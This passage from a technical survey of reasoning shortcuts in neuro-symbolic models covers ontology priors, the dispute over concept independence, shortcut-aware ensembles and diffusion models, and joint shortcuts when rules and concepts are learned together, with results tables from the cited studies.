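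| Method | Digit accuracy | Sum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 14% |
| Fewest changed digits | 1% | 94% |
| Curriculum | 49% | 89% |

Only the sums 0 and 18 have a single candidate, so the added examples must have been pairs of 0s or 9s. The sum of such a pair is as informative as a label for each digit. In this task, a correct reading of 0 determines the other even digits, and a correct reading of 9 determines the other odd ones. The trained model read odd digits well and even digits badly, a difference that Wei and colleagues leave to future work. This pattern would make sense if most of the added examples were pairs of 9s.

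The method has little effect when all examples are about equally difficult. It also has to compare every pair of examples, which means about 450 million comparisons per digit position for a training set of 30,000.

### Soft ontology priors

An ontology here is a list of statements about which concepts can occur together, such as "red and green lights are never on at the same time". *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses these statements to make some concept combinations less probable during training.

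A hard constraint would remove every combination that violates a statement. The soft version multiplies its probability by e^(−βλ), where λ is the weight of the statement and β is the strength of the whole ontology. If both are 1, the combination keeps 37 percent of its probability. With w(c) as the total factor for combination c, the probability of a label becomes

p(y | x) = Σ_(c implies y) w(c) · p(c | x) / Σ_c w(c) · p(c | x)

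A false hard statement can exclude the true concepts altogether, whereas a false soft statement only makes them less probable.

The prior influences training while the model is uncertain, but it doesn't remove any deterministic shortcut. Song and Hoehndorf point out in their proof that if the extractor puts all its probability on one combination, w(c) is a factor in both sums and cancels out. A confident model with wrong concepts therefore still fits the data perfectly.

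The table shows concept F1 scores, out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Best other method without concept labels | Soft prior | All concepts labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 26.7 | 49.8 | 99.1 |
| Addition with four sums | 29.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 |
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 33.0 | 36.2 | 45.6 |
| Three-bit logic | 77.6 | 78.0 | 100.0 |

The large gain on digit addition comes from one statement, that the first digit is never larger than the second. This is true only because Song and Hoehndorf sorted each pair when they built the data set. Without the statement, the score fell to 26.0. The statement specifies which image shows the smaller digit, much like the extra "first digit larger?" label in the multi-task example. This prevents the model from swapping the two digits, an error that a fully disentangled extractor can't make.

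The score rose to 91.5 when the model chose digits using its predicted sum and the ontology. Much of the correction therefore happened after the network had read the images, so a developer who reused only the network would not get the full benefit.

The gain on BDD-OIA was about 3 points, and every method predicted about 77 percent of the actions correctly. Song and Hoehndorf kept a statement only if fewer than 5 percent of the real concept labels violated it. No statement passed for the full set of 21 concepts, so they used no prior. Although the network trained without concept labels, Song and Hoehndorf needed them to choose the ontology.

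An ontology is therefore a form of supervision, though an expert may be able to write a single statement instead of labeling thousands of images. The statement's value depends on whether it separates the concepts that the labels leave ambiguous. When Song and Hoehndorf deleted statements at random, concept scores fell gradually. When they added a false statement that favoured a shortcut, the model moved towards that shortcut as the statement's weight increased.

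### Combining remedies

Some remedies complement each other. On the even and odd sums, for example, combining a shared digit reader with ideal reconstruction leaves only two readings. Adding contrastive learning would exclude neither, because it targets the merging of different digits, as reconstruction does. A single labeled digit would exclude the wrong reading.

Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey that smoothing conflicts with both concept labels and reconstruction. Smoothing penalises certainty, whereas labels reward certainty about the right concept and a decoder needs concepts that carry as much information as possible. Entropy maximisation avoids this conflict because a model can be certain about each image and still use all the concepts equally often. Even compatible remedies can be hard to combine, since each adds a loss term and a weight to tune.

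If the four scenes are equally common, no combination of reconstruction, contrastive learning, entropy and smoothing can distinguish the correct driving model from the one that swaps red lights and pedestrians. Both models predict the same labels and incur the same penalties, so their total loss is the same.

Such a remedy can at most change how often training arrives at each reading, and in this example it can't do even that. Swapping the two hazards changes neither the driving rule nor the distribution of random starting weights. So for every run that ends with the correct names, an equally probable run, with the two outputs exchanged, ends with the swapped names.

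The even and odd sums are less symmetric. The reversed reading fits the training data as well as the correct one, but a partly trained model's loss can differ between the two readings, so a penalty or a different learning rate may make the correct one more likely. The task is still unlearnable by He and Li's criterion as long as both readings fit, however often training finds the correct one.

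## Can a model tell which of its concepts may be wrong?

When the data can't separate pedestrians from red lights, a driving model may still be able to indicate uncertainty about which of the two is in the scene. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut-aware model as one that predicts labels correctly, is confident about the concepts that shortcuts don't affect, and is uncertain about the others, so users can tell which concepts to distrust.

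Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors don't indicate which of their concepts may be wrong. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half, the addition task with four sums. All three got about 43 percent of the digits right, with calibration errors of around 70 percent on the digits. Their confidence in the sums didn't reveal the problem. DeepProbLog's calibration error on the sums, for example, was only 2 percent.

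### Mixing shortcuts

A model can become aware by mixing deterministic shortcuts, which leaves the labels correct. Suppose concept labels have fixed the meaning of "green light", but pedestrians and red lights are still ambiguous. One shortcut classifies both hazards as red lights, and another classifies both as pedestrians. A model that gives each shortcut a weight of 0.5 will assign equal probability to "red light only" and "pedestrian only" when given an image of a pedestrian, but it stays certain about green lights because the two shortcuts agree on them.

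The training data don't determine how much weight each concept map gets in the mixture. BEARS aims for the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the labels allow. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition of awareness. It calls a type of model weakly aware of a set of concept maps if the model can represent at least one mixture that gives every map some weight, and completely aware if it can represent every possible mixture of them.

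### Why independent concepts get in the way

Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't represent such mixtures, because they treat the concepts as independent given the image. In two-bit XOR with a shared digit reader, for example, the only shortcut is the double flip described earlier, so for true bits (1, 0) an aware model gives a probability of 0.5 each to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

An independent model has only one probability for each bit. To represent full uncertainty about both bits, it has to set both probabilities to 0.5, which gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two of them, (0, 0) and (1, 1), have the wrong label, so the correct label gets a probability of only 0.5. Digit addition has the same problem. If a model treats the digits independently and gives probability both to reading a 4 and a 6 correctly and to reading them as a 9 and a 1, it also gives probability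 to (4, 1) and (9, 6), whose sums are 5 and 15 instead of 10.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved a general version of this result using implicants. An implicant is a set of concept values that guarantees the label whatever the other concepts are. For example, "there is a pedestrian" is an implicant of "stop". They showed that an independent model can give the right label a probability of 1 only if the concepts it is certain about form an implicant. To predict "stop" with certainty, it must be certain of a pedestrian or certain of a red light, and it can be unsure only about the other. In XOR, it must be certain of both bits. Training on labels therefore pushes the model towards confident concepts even when the data give no reason to prefer them.

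The same study showed that the best solutions are often disconnected. In digit addition, a model that treats the digits as independent can't move gradually from one valid pair to another without making the label less probable on the way. This result concerns the predicted probabilities rather than the network's weights, so it doesn't directly measure how hard training is.

The 2025 study applied the argument to shortcuts. Each true combination has a set of combinations that the fitting maps could turn it into. An independent model can be completely aware only if every such set contains either one combination or two that differ in exactly one concept. XOR fails because (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in both bits. A rule that depends only on the first bit passes because the model can be certain of that bit and unsure of the second. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules meaningless in practice,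 although the simple driving rule ignores green lights.

They also trained an independent model on XOR 20 times. The model learned to predict the labels in every run, but in 11 runs it learned the flipped digits with high confidence.

### The dispute over independence

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) object to the 2024 analysis. The main example in that analysis is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on, and its loss covers only examples that obey this constraint. Faronius and Dos Martires argue that the semantic loss should also include examples that violate the constraint, and that leaving them out causes the bias towards certainty.

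To test this, they represented each lamp with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labeled each pair by whether it obeyed the constraint. An independent model trained on both kinds of pairs learned to read the digits almost perfectly. When it was trained only on pairs that obeyed the constraint, it predicted that both lamps were off for every image.

They also trained a joint model, which took both images as input and had one output for each of the four combinations. For pairs that obeyed the constraint, one of the three permitted outputs got most of the probability, whichever lamp was on. Faronius and Dos Martires attribute this to a winner-take-all effect, in which each training step increases the lead of whichever permitted output is already most probable.

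The counts given earlier explain both results. The constraint has the same structure as "C₁ or C₂", with on and off swapped, so 27 maps fit if the network reads both images together, but only the correct map fits if it reads them separately. The independent model had an advantage because it read the images separately and so had no shortcut to learn.

van Krieken and colleagues make this last point in their reply. A pair with both lamps on is the only kind that breaks the constraint, so it teaches the model what a 1 looks like, and the other pairs then teach it what a 0 looks like. They repeated the traffic-light test alongside XOR, which does have a shortcut, and added an autoregressive model, which predicts the first digit and then uses it to predict the second. Some models were trained on the labels alone. Others had a uniform target, which asks for equal probabilities on all combinations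 that fit the label. Every model in the table predicted more than 99 percent of labels correctly.

| Model and training | Traffic light, digits right | Traffic light, calibration error | XOR, digits right | XOR, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, labels | 99.9% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Joint, labels | 69.3% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Joint, uniform target | 75.7% | 0.8% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
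| Autoregressive, labels | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Autoregressive, uniform target | 88.8% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 10.2% |

No row of the table does well on both XOR and the traffic light. The autoregressive model can represent dependent concepts, but when trained on labels alone it was as overconfident on XOR as the independent model. Dropping independence only makes awareness possible; the training objective also has to encourage it. The uniform target did so on XOR but made the autoregressive model worse on the traffic light, probably because it pushes the model to be uncertain even about digits that can be determined from the data.

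Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that independence doesn't limit what DeepProbLog can express, because its programs can combine independent random choices into any distribution. For XOR, a programmer could add a hidden coin toss that decides whether to flip both bits. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but point out that it requires adding variables to the program, and standard benchmarks use fixed programs without them.

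The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Independence does no harm on the traffic-light task, where the data determine the concepts, but it prevents awareness on XOR, where they don't. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent as a misconception, and calls independence a modelling choice.

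### Ensembles that disagree

BEARS, introduced in 2024, avoids the independence restriction by averaging several models. Each model may predict its concepts independently, but their average can represent dependent concepts. Averaging the two XOR readings, for instance, gives a probability of 0.5 each to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 to the other combinations.

The method trains the members one after another. Member t maximises

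log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ p̄(c | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c | x))

where p̄ is the average concept distribution of all members so far, including the new one. The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards concepts that differ from the average, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new member. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning.

Suppose the first member labels a pedestrian as "red light only". If the second does the same, the diversity term is 0. If the second labels it "pedestrian only", the term is ln 2, or about 0.69. Labelling the road as empty would also give 0.69, but the second member would then predict "go", which the first term would penalise heavily.

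In theory, the ensemble may need as many members as there are maps that fit the data, but often far fewer are enough. With red lights and pedestrians as the only concepts, 27 maps fit the driving rule, but three members can reach the maximum entropy if, for every hazard, each predicts a different "stop" combination. The experiments used ensembles of 5 to 10 members, and training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

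On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for digits from 69 to 37 percent, and from 87 to 38 percent on new combinations of digits. An ordinary ensemble, which lacks the diversity term for concepts, reduced these errors only to 64 and 77 percent. The results for the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks were similar. However, BEARS increased DeepProbLog's calibration error for the sums from 2 to 9 percent.

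BEARS was uncertain about every digit name except 0. Doubt about a prediction of 1 is warranted because one of the two wrong readings labels a 3 as "1", even though the four sums fix how the model reads an image of a 1.

On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, the improvement was larger for groups of concepts than for all 21 together. Calibration error fell from 75 to 14 percent for the concepts used to predict "forward" and "stop", and from 59 to 2 percent for those used to predict "turn left".

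### Revealing concepts one at a time

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, replaced the ensemble with one network. Their model, NeSyDM, starts with every concept masked, meaning that its value is hidden. The network predicts the masked concepts from the image, reveals some of them, and uses these to predict the rest.

When the true XOR bits are (1, 0), an aware NeSyDM first reveals one bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then predicts the opposite value for the other bit, so it produces (1, 0) and (0, 1) each half the time. The network still predicts the masked concepts independently within each step, so existing methods for computing label probabilities still work. But if it revealed both bits in the same step, each of the four combinations would again have probability 0.25.

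Training doesn't provide the true concepts, so the model has to propose a combination that fits the label and learn from that. The loss has three parts:

- **Concept loss.** The method masks some of the proposed concepts, and the network must restore them.
- **Label loss.** The network's predictions for the masked concepts must imply the correct label.
- **Entropy.** A reward for uncertainty encourages the proposals to cover all the combinations that fit.

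van Krieken and colleagues found the weights of these parts critical, and XOR suggests why. With equal weights and the masking schedule from their experiments, the aware model has a concept loss of ln 2, a label loss of (ln 2)/3 and an entropy reward of ln 2, for a total of about 0.23. A model that commits to one reading has a total of 0. The label loss makes the difference, because it penalises the aware model whenever both bits are masked. If the other weights stay at 1, the entropy needs a weight above 4/3 before awareness pays.

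Calculating the exact entropy requires too much computation, so van Krieken and colleagues tried two approximations. The first measures uncertainty only over combinations that fit the label, which requires compiling the rules into an efficient form. The second measures it over all combinations. The table uses the first for the digit tasks and the second for BDD-OIA, where they report no result for the first.

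| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS with DeepProbLog | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, digits right | 42.8% | 43.3% | 71.2% |
| MNIST-Half, calibration error | 69.4% | 36.8% | 4.6% |
| Even and odd sums, digits right | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20.3% |
| Even and odd sums, calibration error | 81.0% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 score | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| BDD-OIA, calibration error | 38.9% | 16.0% | 18.9% |

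NeSyDM was much better calibrated than BEARS on the digit tasks, but slightly worse calibrated on real street scenes. Its results also depend on which approximation it uses. With the second, it got only 0.4 percent of the digits right on the even and odd sums, and its calibration error was 20.9 percent.

NeSyDM's accuracy of 20.3 percent in the table is close to what random guessing among the possible values would give. Each digit in that task has six possible values, one for each reading that fits, so a model that gave all six equal probability and picked one at random would be right 17 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that NeSyDM resolved the ambiguity, but its low calibration error shows that its confidence was about as low as it should be.

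NeSyDM can handle large problems. In one task, it estimated the cost of crossing each cell of a 30 × 30 map, with five possible costs per cell, so that a standard algorithm could find the lowest-cost route. It found the right route 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for the best other method that predicts discrete costs. This test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell which of its concepts may be wrong. Prediction also takes extra computation, because the model draws several sets of concepts for each image and takes a majority vote on the label. Without an efficient form of the rules, training relies on splitting the label into parts that can each give feedback, such as the cells of a route.

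*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) proposes averaging a single trained model over every renaming of the concepts that leaves the labels unchanged. On handwritten digits from 0 to 5, sorted into three groups, this reduced the calibration error for ambiguous digits from 58.8 to 1.3 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for BEARS and 2.1 percent for NeSyDM. However, the method was given the correct set of renamings in advance.

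### Choosing which concepts to label

An aware model can also show which concept labels would be most useful. Suppose a driving model gives equal probability to the correct reading and one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. The two readings agree on scenes with neither hazard and scenes with both, so labeling those scenes would not help distinguish them. They disagree on a scene with only a pedestrian, where the concept entropy is ln 2. If the extractor reads all such scenes the same way, one label is enough to rule out the swap.

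This approach is a form of active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people label. The developer can request labels for all the concepts in the most uncertain image, or for the single most uncertain concept in any image. An overconfident model can't make useful selections, because its confidence is as high for wrong concepts as for right ones.

The BEARS study trained DeepProbLog on Kandinsky patterns with concept labels for 10 red squares, then requested labels for more objects. When BEARS chose the objects, concept accuracy exceeded 90 percent after 50 requests. Choosing them by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random, and accuracy levelled off at around 75 percent with both methods. Because neither alternative reached 90 percent, the experiment doesn't show how many fewer labels BEARS needs to reach that accuracy. It also covers only one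 artificial task.

Uncertainty can also come from the image, for instance when a van hides part of a crossing. Choosing what to label by entropy alone may select such images, and labeling them does little to resolve a shortcut.

### What awareness can't do

Knowing that some concepts may be wrong doesn't correct them. If the autonomous ambulance's extractor assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "red light only" and "pedestrian only" whenever it sees either hazard, the ambulance can't tell when it may proceed. A developer could protect pedestrians by making it stop whenever it is unsure. But the ambulance would then also wait at every red light, so its emergency rule would be useless until someone supplied the missing labels.

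Awareness also depends on the rules being correct. In the earlier example, the concepts do not include the fallen tree, so any mixture that predicts "stop" with certainty gives the true concepts a probability of 0.

An ensemble's uncertainty covers only the alternatives that its members have learned. On the even and odd sums, if five members each assign a digit a single value, they cover at most five of its six possible values, and the correct value may be missing.

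## What happens when the rules are learned together with the concepts?

In most of the models described so far, a developer supplies the rules. If a model learns the rules along with the concepts, wrong rules can compensate for wrong concepts, so many more solutions fit the same labels.

Concept bottleneck models, such as the one tested on SDD-OIA, are the best-known models that learn rules and concepts together. The layer that computes the label from the concepts is usually linear, so people can inspect its weights to see which concepts led to a prediction. Many learn from images with concept labels, while others get those labels from pretrained models or try to discover concepts without them. Some neuro-symbolic models also learn their inference layer. Deep Symbolic Learning, for instance, learns a truth table with one entry for each combination of concept values.

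### Concepts without names

A developer who writes the rules also names the concepts in them. When a model learns its own rules without concept labels, its concepts have no names, and someone has to work out what "concept 1" responds to before they can interpret it. Nothing in the training data indicates that concept 1 should be the red light and concept 2 the pedestrian.

Bortolotti and colleagues therefore proposed a looser standard in 2025, which they call intended semantics. The learned concepts may be in a different order from the true ones and may use different names for their values, as long as each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept and the rules undo the changes. If π reorders the concepts, ψ renames their values and β* is the correct inference layer, the conditions are

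α(g) = ψ(π(g))

β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

For example, concept 1 might be on when there is no pedestrian, and concept 2 when there is a red light. The matching rule is "stop if concept 1 is off or concept 2 is on". This model has intended semantics and gives the right label for every combination of concepts, including any missing from its training data.

By this standard, a model that swaps pedestrians and red lights is acceptable, because the swap only reorders the concepts. With fixed rules, the same swap is a shortcut, because people read the names in the rules literally. Under the 2025 definition, an ordinary reasoning shortcut is also a joint one only if renaming can't undo it, as when a model merges the two hazards. Marconato and colleagues make a broader claim in their survey, that every ordinary shortcut is also a joint one.

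### Wrong concepts, wrong rules, or both

A joint reasoning shortcut is a combination of concepts and rules that fits the training labels perfectly but doesn't have the intended meaning. The concepts may be wrong while the rules are right, as when a driving model classifies two kinds of hazard as red lights but has the correct rule of stopping for either kind.

The rules may also be wrong while the concepts are right. Suppose pedestrians appear in the training images only when the light is red. A model that recognises both perfectly can learn the rule "stop if there is a red light", which doesn't use the pedestrian concept. It predicts every training label correctly, but it won't stop for a pedestrian when there is no red light.

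In the standard example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a model learns both the wrong concepts and the wrong rule. The input is two handwritten digits, and the label is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The training data contain every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by reading only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), then subtracting the second value from the first.

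| Kind of pair | Example | Learned concepts | c₁ − c₂ | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, even | 7, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, odd (unseen) | 2, 7 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The model outputs −1 for the unseen pairs, which isn't a valid label. A model with the correct rule built in could also learn only to tell odd numbers from even ones, but it would still get the unseen pairs right, because 0 + 1 is odd.

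### Counting joint shortcuts

The counting formula for fixed rules extends to this case by running over pairs of concept maps and rules:

Σ_(α, β) 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support} − C

C is the number of pairs with intended semantics. For two binary concepts, there are two possible orders and two ways to name the values of each concept, so C = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The rule 2C₁ + C₂ gives each of the four combinations of two binary concepts its own label, so it allows no shortcuts when fixed. When a flexible model learns the rule, any of the 4! = 24 one-to-one maps from true to learned combinations can fit the labels, because the learned rule can adjust to the map. Eight of these maps have the intended semantics, and the other 16 are joint shortcuts. In one of the shortcuts, the second learned concept indicates whether the two true concepts differ. All 16 disappear if the extractor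 reads each concept separately.

Reading each image separately does not ensure intended semantics when the label is whether a sum is odd or even. With the digits 0 to 3, one reader for both images and every pair in the data, 32 maps from digits to concepts fit the data if the rule is fixed. If the model learns the rule, it can merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, using only two of its four concept values. These two values reach only four of the 16 entries in its truth table. Each of the other 12 can be odd or even, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 tables. There are 12 ways to assign the two values, so this merging gives 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 solutions. Altogether, 55,320 solutions fit the data, and only 24 have intended semantics.

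Bortolotti and colleagues extended countrss to estimate these numbers. Their figures are about twice as large because they also let the model swap the two digits.

| Number of digits | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.45 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.39 × 10²⁰ | 4.21 million |

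Most of the growth therefore comes from table entries that the model never uses. They don't affect its predictions, but anyone who reads the table as an explanation will see them.

### When zero joint shortcuts is enough

The identifiability theorem described earlier also covers learned rules. Under the same assumptions, including extremality, if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that maximizes the likelihood has the intended semantics.

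Ordinary digit addition has no joint shortcuts if the same classifier handles both images and the data contain all pairs of digits. If the classifier merged two digits, the model would predict the same sum for pairs with different sums, so the classifier has to distinguish all ten. The data then determine every entry of the addition table.

Deep Symbolic Learning satisfies extremality, but a concept bottleneck model with a linear layer may not. Bortolotti and colleagues showed that such a layer satisfies it if, for each combination of concepts, one label's weight exceeds the weights of all other labels by a large enough margin.

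The proof also assumes that only one concept map fits any given set of rules, which isn't always true. In two-bit XOR with a shared reader, the correct reading and one that flips both bits fit the same rule, and both have intended semantics. An ensemble that averages the two predicts every label correctly, but it gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal probability, so no renaming can recover the bits. The theorem needs a further condition for symmetric rules like this one.

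### Matching concepts to names after training

Anonymous concepts need names before anyone can use them. The usual tool is the Hungarian algorithm, which uses some annotated images to match learned values one-to-one with true values so that the total correlation is as high as possible. If a model consistently assigns value 7 to images of 4s and value 2 to images of 9s, the algorithm matches 7 with 4 and 2 with 9. Applying the same matching to the learned rules makes them readable.

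Matching fails when the model merges true values. A model that only distinguishes odd from even uses two values for ten digits, so the algorithm can correctly name at most two digits. If all digits are equally common, the model's concept accuracy is 20 percent after the best possible matching. Its F1 score, averaged over the ten digits, is 0.07. The two matched digits score 1/3 each, because only a fifth of the images assigned to each value show the right digit, and the other eight digits score 0.

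### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five models that learn their rules, and compared them with DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules. The first was a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. The second was a self-explaining neural network, which weights its concepts with a second network and learns to reconstruct the image. The third was Deep Symbolic Learning, which uses fuzzy logic. The fourth was a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilistic logic instead, and the fifth was a BEARS ensemble of that variant, in which several extractors share one learned truth table. All the models processed each object separately.

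The table shows average F1 scores, out of 100, over five runs. To score the rules, Bortolotti and colleagues renamed the true concepts to match the model's and fed them to the learned inference layer. The parity task here includes all pairs of digits.

| Model | Concepts, addition | Rules, addition | Concepts, parity | Rules, parity | Collapse, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 99 | given | 43 | given | 0.36 |
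| Concept bottleneck | 99 | 100 | 9 | 54 | 0.66 |
| Self-explaining network | 80 | 75 | 49 | 53 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 98 | 100 | 7 | 52 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic variant | 92 | 90 | 7 | 50 | 0.80 |
| BEARS ensemble | 87 | 67 | 30 | 36 | 0.22 |

On the addition task, which allows no joint shortcuts, most models learned both the digits and the rule. On the parity task, every model scored at least 90 for the labels but none scored above 49 for the concepts, and the learned rules were no better than guessing.

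Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant scored 7 for concepts with a collapse of 0.80, which is exactly what a model would get if it only distinguished odd from even. This would also explain their rule scores, because such a model uses only four of the 100 entries in its truth table and training leaves the other 96 more or less arbitrary.

Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the merging to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest function that fits the training data. Two concept values and a four-entry table are simpler than ten values and a hundred entries. DeepProbLog was trained on the same labels and merged fewer digits, which suggests that learning the rule makes merging more likely, although the models also differ in other ways.

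The third task used rendered scenes from CLEVR, with two to four objects per image and three classes defined by logical formulas. One class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. The concept bottleneck model and the probabilistic variant both scored 99 for labels, about 20 for concepts and 1 for rules. DeepProbLog scored only 25 for concepts even with the correct rules.

For addition, the concept bottleneck model in the table was trained with an extra term that rewarded it for using all its concept values. Without that term, it still scored 98 for the sums, but its concept score fell from 99 to 74 and its rule score from 100 to 37. Addition has no deterministic joint shortcuts, so a likely reason is that the model isn't guaranteed to meet the theorem's extremality condition. A layer without that guarantee can use intermediate probabilities to carry information that the concept names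 don't capture.

### Why correct concepts don't guarantee correct rules

Concept labels constrain the extractor, but the inference layer learns only from combinations that occur in the data. Bortolotti and colleagues measured this by training concept bottleneck models on the version of the parity task without (even, odd) pairs, using concept labels, rule labels, both or neither. A rule label is a pair of true digits with the correct answer, which goes directly to the inference layer without an image. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

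| Concept labels | Rule labels | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rules, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| none | all | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| all | none | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| all | all | 97 | 97 | 69 |

Without concept labels, the models got almost every unseen pair wrong, as a model that had learned subtraction would. With all the concept labels, they did better but still failed on most unseen pairs. The inference layer has separate weights for each pair of digits, so what it learns from a 7 followed by a 2 doesn't carry over to a 2 followed by a 7.

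Only models with both kinds of labels did well on unseen pairs. The rule labels appear to have covered all 100 pairs, including those missing from the images, so this result depended on supplying the whole rule. Even then, the rule score on unseen pairs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.

Rule labels alone had little effect because the concepts were still wrong. The rule scores in that row may also be too low, because the inference layer learned the rule for the true digit names but the test renamed the digits to match the model's wrong concepts.

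### Remedies that don't carry over

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the remedies developed for fixed rules on the full parity task, using the concept bottleneck model and the probabilistic variant of Deep Symbolic Learning. Concept labels improved every measure. Reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning didn't improve the concepts or the rules any further, even in combination, although contrastive learning did reduce collapse.

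This result is puzzling, because merging digits is the only deterministic joint shortcut on this task when one reader handles both digits. A reader that gives each digit its own value has the intended semantics once its rules fit all the pairs. But a low collapse score doesn't prove that the reader separates the digits. A model could assign one value to thin 4s and 6s and another to thick 4s and 6s. It would use many values and predict every label correctly, but none of its values would stand for a digit. The self-explaining network may have done something similar, since it had almost no collapse but a concept score of only 49.

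If the extractor is flexible, joint shortcuts can remain even when it keeps all combinations of true concepts distinct. Ideal reconstruction, or enough additional tasks, can ensure this separation. But with two binary concepts, 24 one-to-one maps satisfy it, and 16 of them are joint shortcuts.

Rule labels become impractical as the number of combinations grows. Each CLEVR object has 96 possible descriptions, so scenes with two to four objects allow about 86 million combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues supplied labels for at most 500 of them, and the learned rules did not generalise to the rest.

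In their survey, Marconato and colleagues recommend preventing collapse first and renaming the concepts afterwards. They say nobody knows whether stronger remedies for joint shortcuts exist, and finite-sample statistical theory doesn't yet cover models that learn their rules.

### Learning an automaton and its symbols

The same problem arises for agents that learn from rewards. The neural reward machines described earlier learn to recognise events, but a developer supplies the automaton that tracks progress through the task. The model in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) instead learns the symbols, the automaton's transitions and the reward for each state from sequences of observations and rewards.

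At each step, a network gives each symbol j a probability p_j for the current observation. The model then updates its probabilities q for the automaton's states and predicts the reward r:

q_t = Σ_j p_j · (q_(t−1) T_j)

r_t = q_t R

T_j is the learned transition table for symbol j, and R contains the learned reward probabilities for each state. A temperature setting can push the entries of both towards 0 or 1, so that together they behave like an ordinary automaton. The agent chooses its actions using the observation and q_t.

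Dewidar and Umili tested the model in a grid world where agents had to visit certain items, sometimes in a set order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agents saw either their coordinates or an image of the grid. Agents using the model generally earned more reward than agents using recurrent neural networks, which summarise the past without an explicit automaton. The advantage was largest on tasks with items to avoid, where a mistake brought an immediate penalty.

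The study measured rewards, so it doesn't establish that the symbols stood for the right items. If the model swaps the symbols for the pickaxe and the gem, along with their transition tables, its predictions stay the same. Rewards were also a poor guide to the right size of the automaton, since models with 5 and 30 states performed almost equally well. Dewidar and Umili acknowledge as a limitation that they gave the model the correct number of symbols, which a developer often wouldn't know.

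A related method by Umili and Capobianco (2025) reduces the number of states and symbols together. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, it does so using shortcut detection and produces automata that are much more compact and easier to explain. In principle, if two symbols always lead to the same transitions, a model can merge them without changing any predicted reward. This simplifies the automaton for the current task but can remove distinctions that another task needs. If the first task ignores both gems and lava, a model that merges them can't help an agent collect gems and avoid lava later.

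## Do pretrained models supply correctly grounded concepts and rules?

A model pretrained on captioned images already has names for many concepts. To match street scenes with their captions, it must associate "red light" with one kind of object and "pedestrian" with another, because the two aren't interchangeable in captions the way they are in a driving rule. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work partly like two of the remedies described earlier, concept labels and multi-task training, but they urge caution because pretrained models still fail on some basic visual concepts.

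Suppose a developer asks such a model whether an image contains a pedestrian and passes the answer to a fixed rule. The action labels then have no influence on the concepts, so the concepts depend on how accurate the model's answers are, not on the fact that 27 maps fit the driving rule. This protection lasts only while the pretrained model stays frozen. If the developer fine-tunes it on action labels alone, those labels won't stop it from drifting into a shortcut.

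### Prompting instead of training

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should usually prompt a large pretrained model for the concepts and leave the reasoning to a program. They compared this approach with Scallop, which trains a network through a logic program much as DeepProbLog does. The table shows each approach's share of correct final answers, using the best prompted model for each task.

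| Task | Scallop, trained | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
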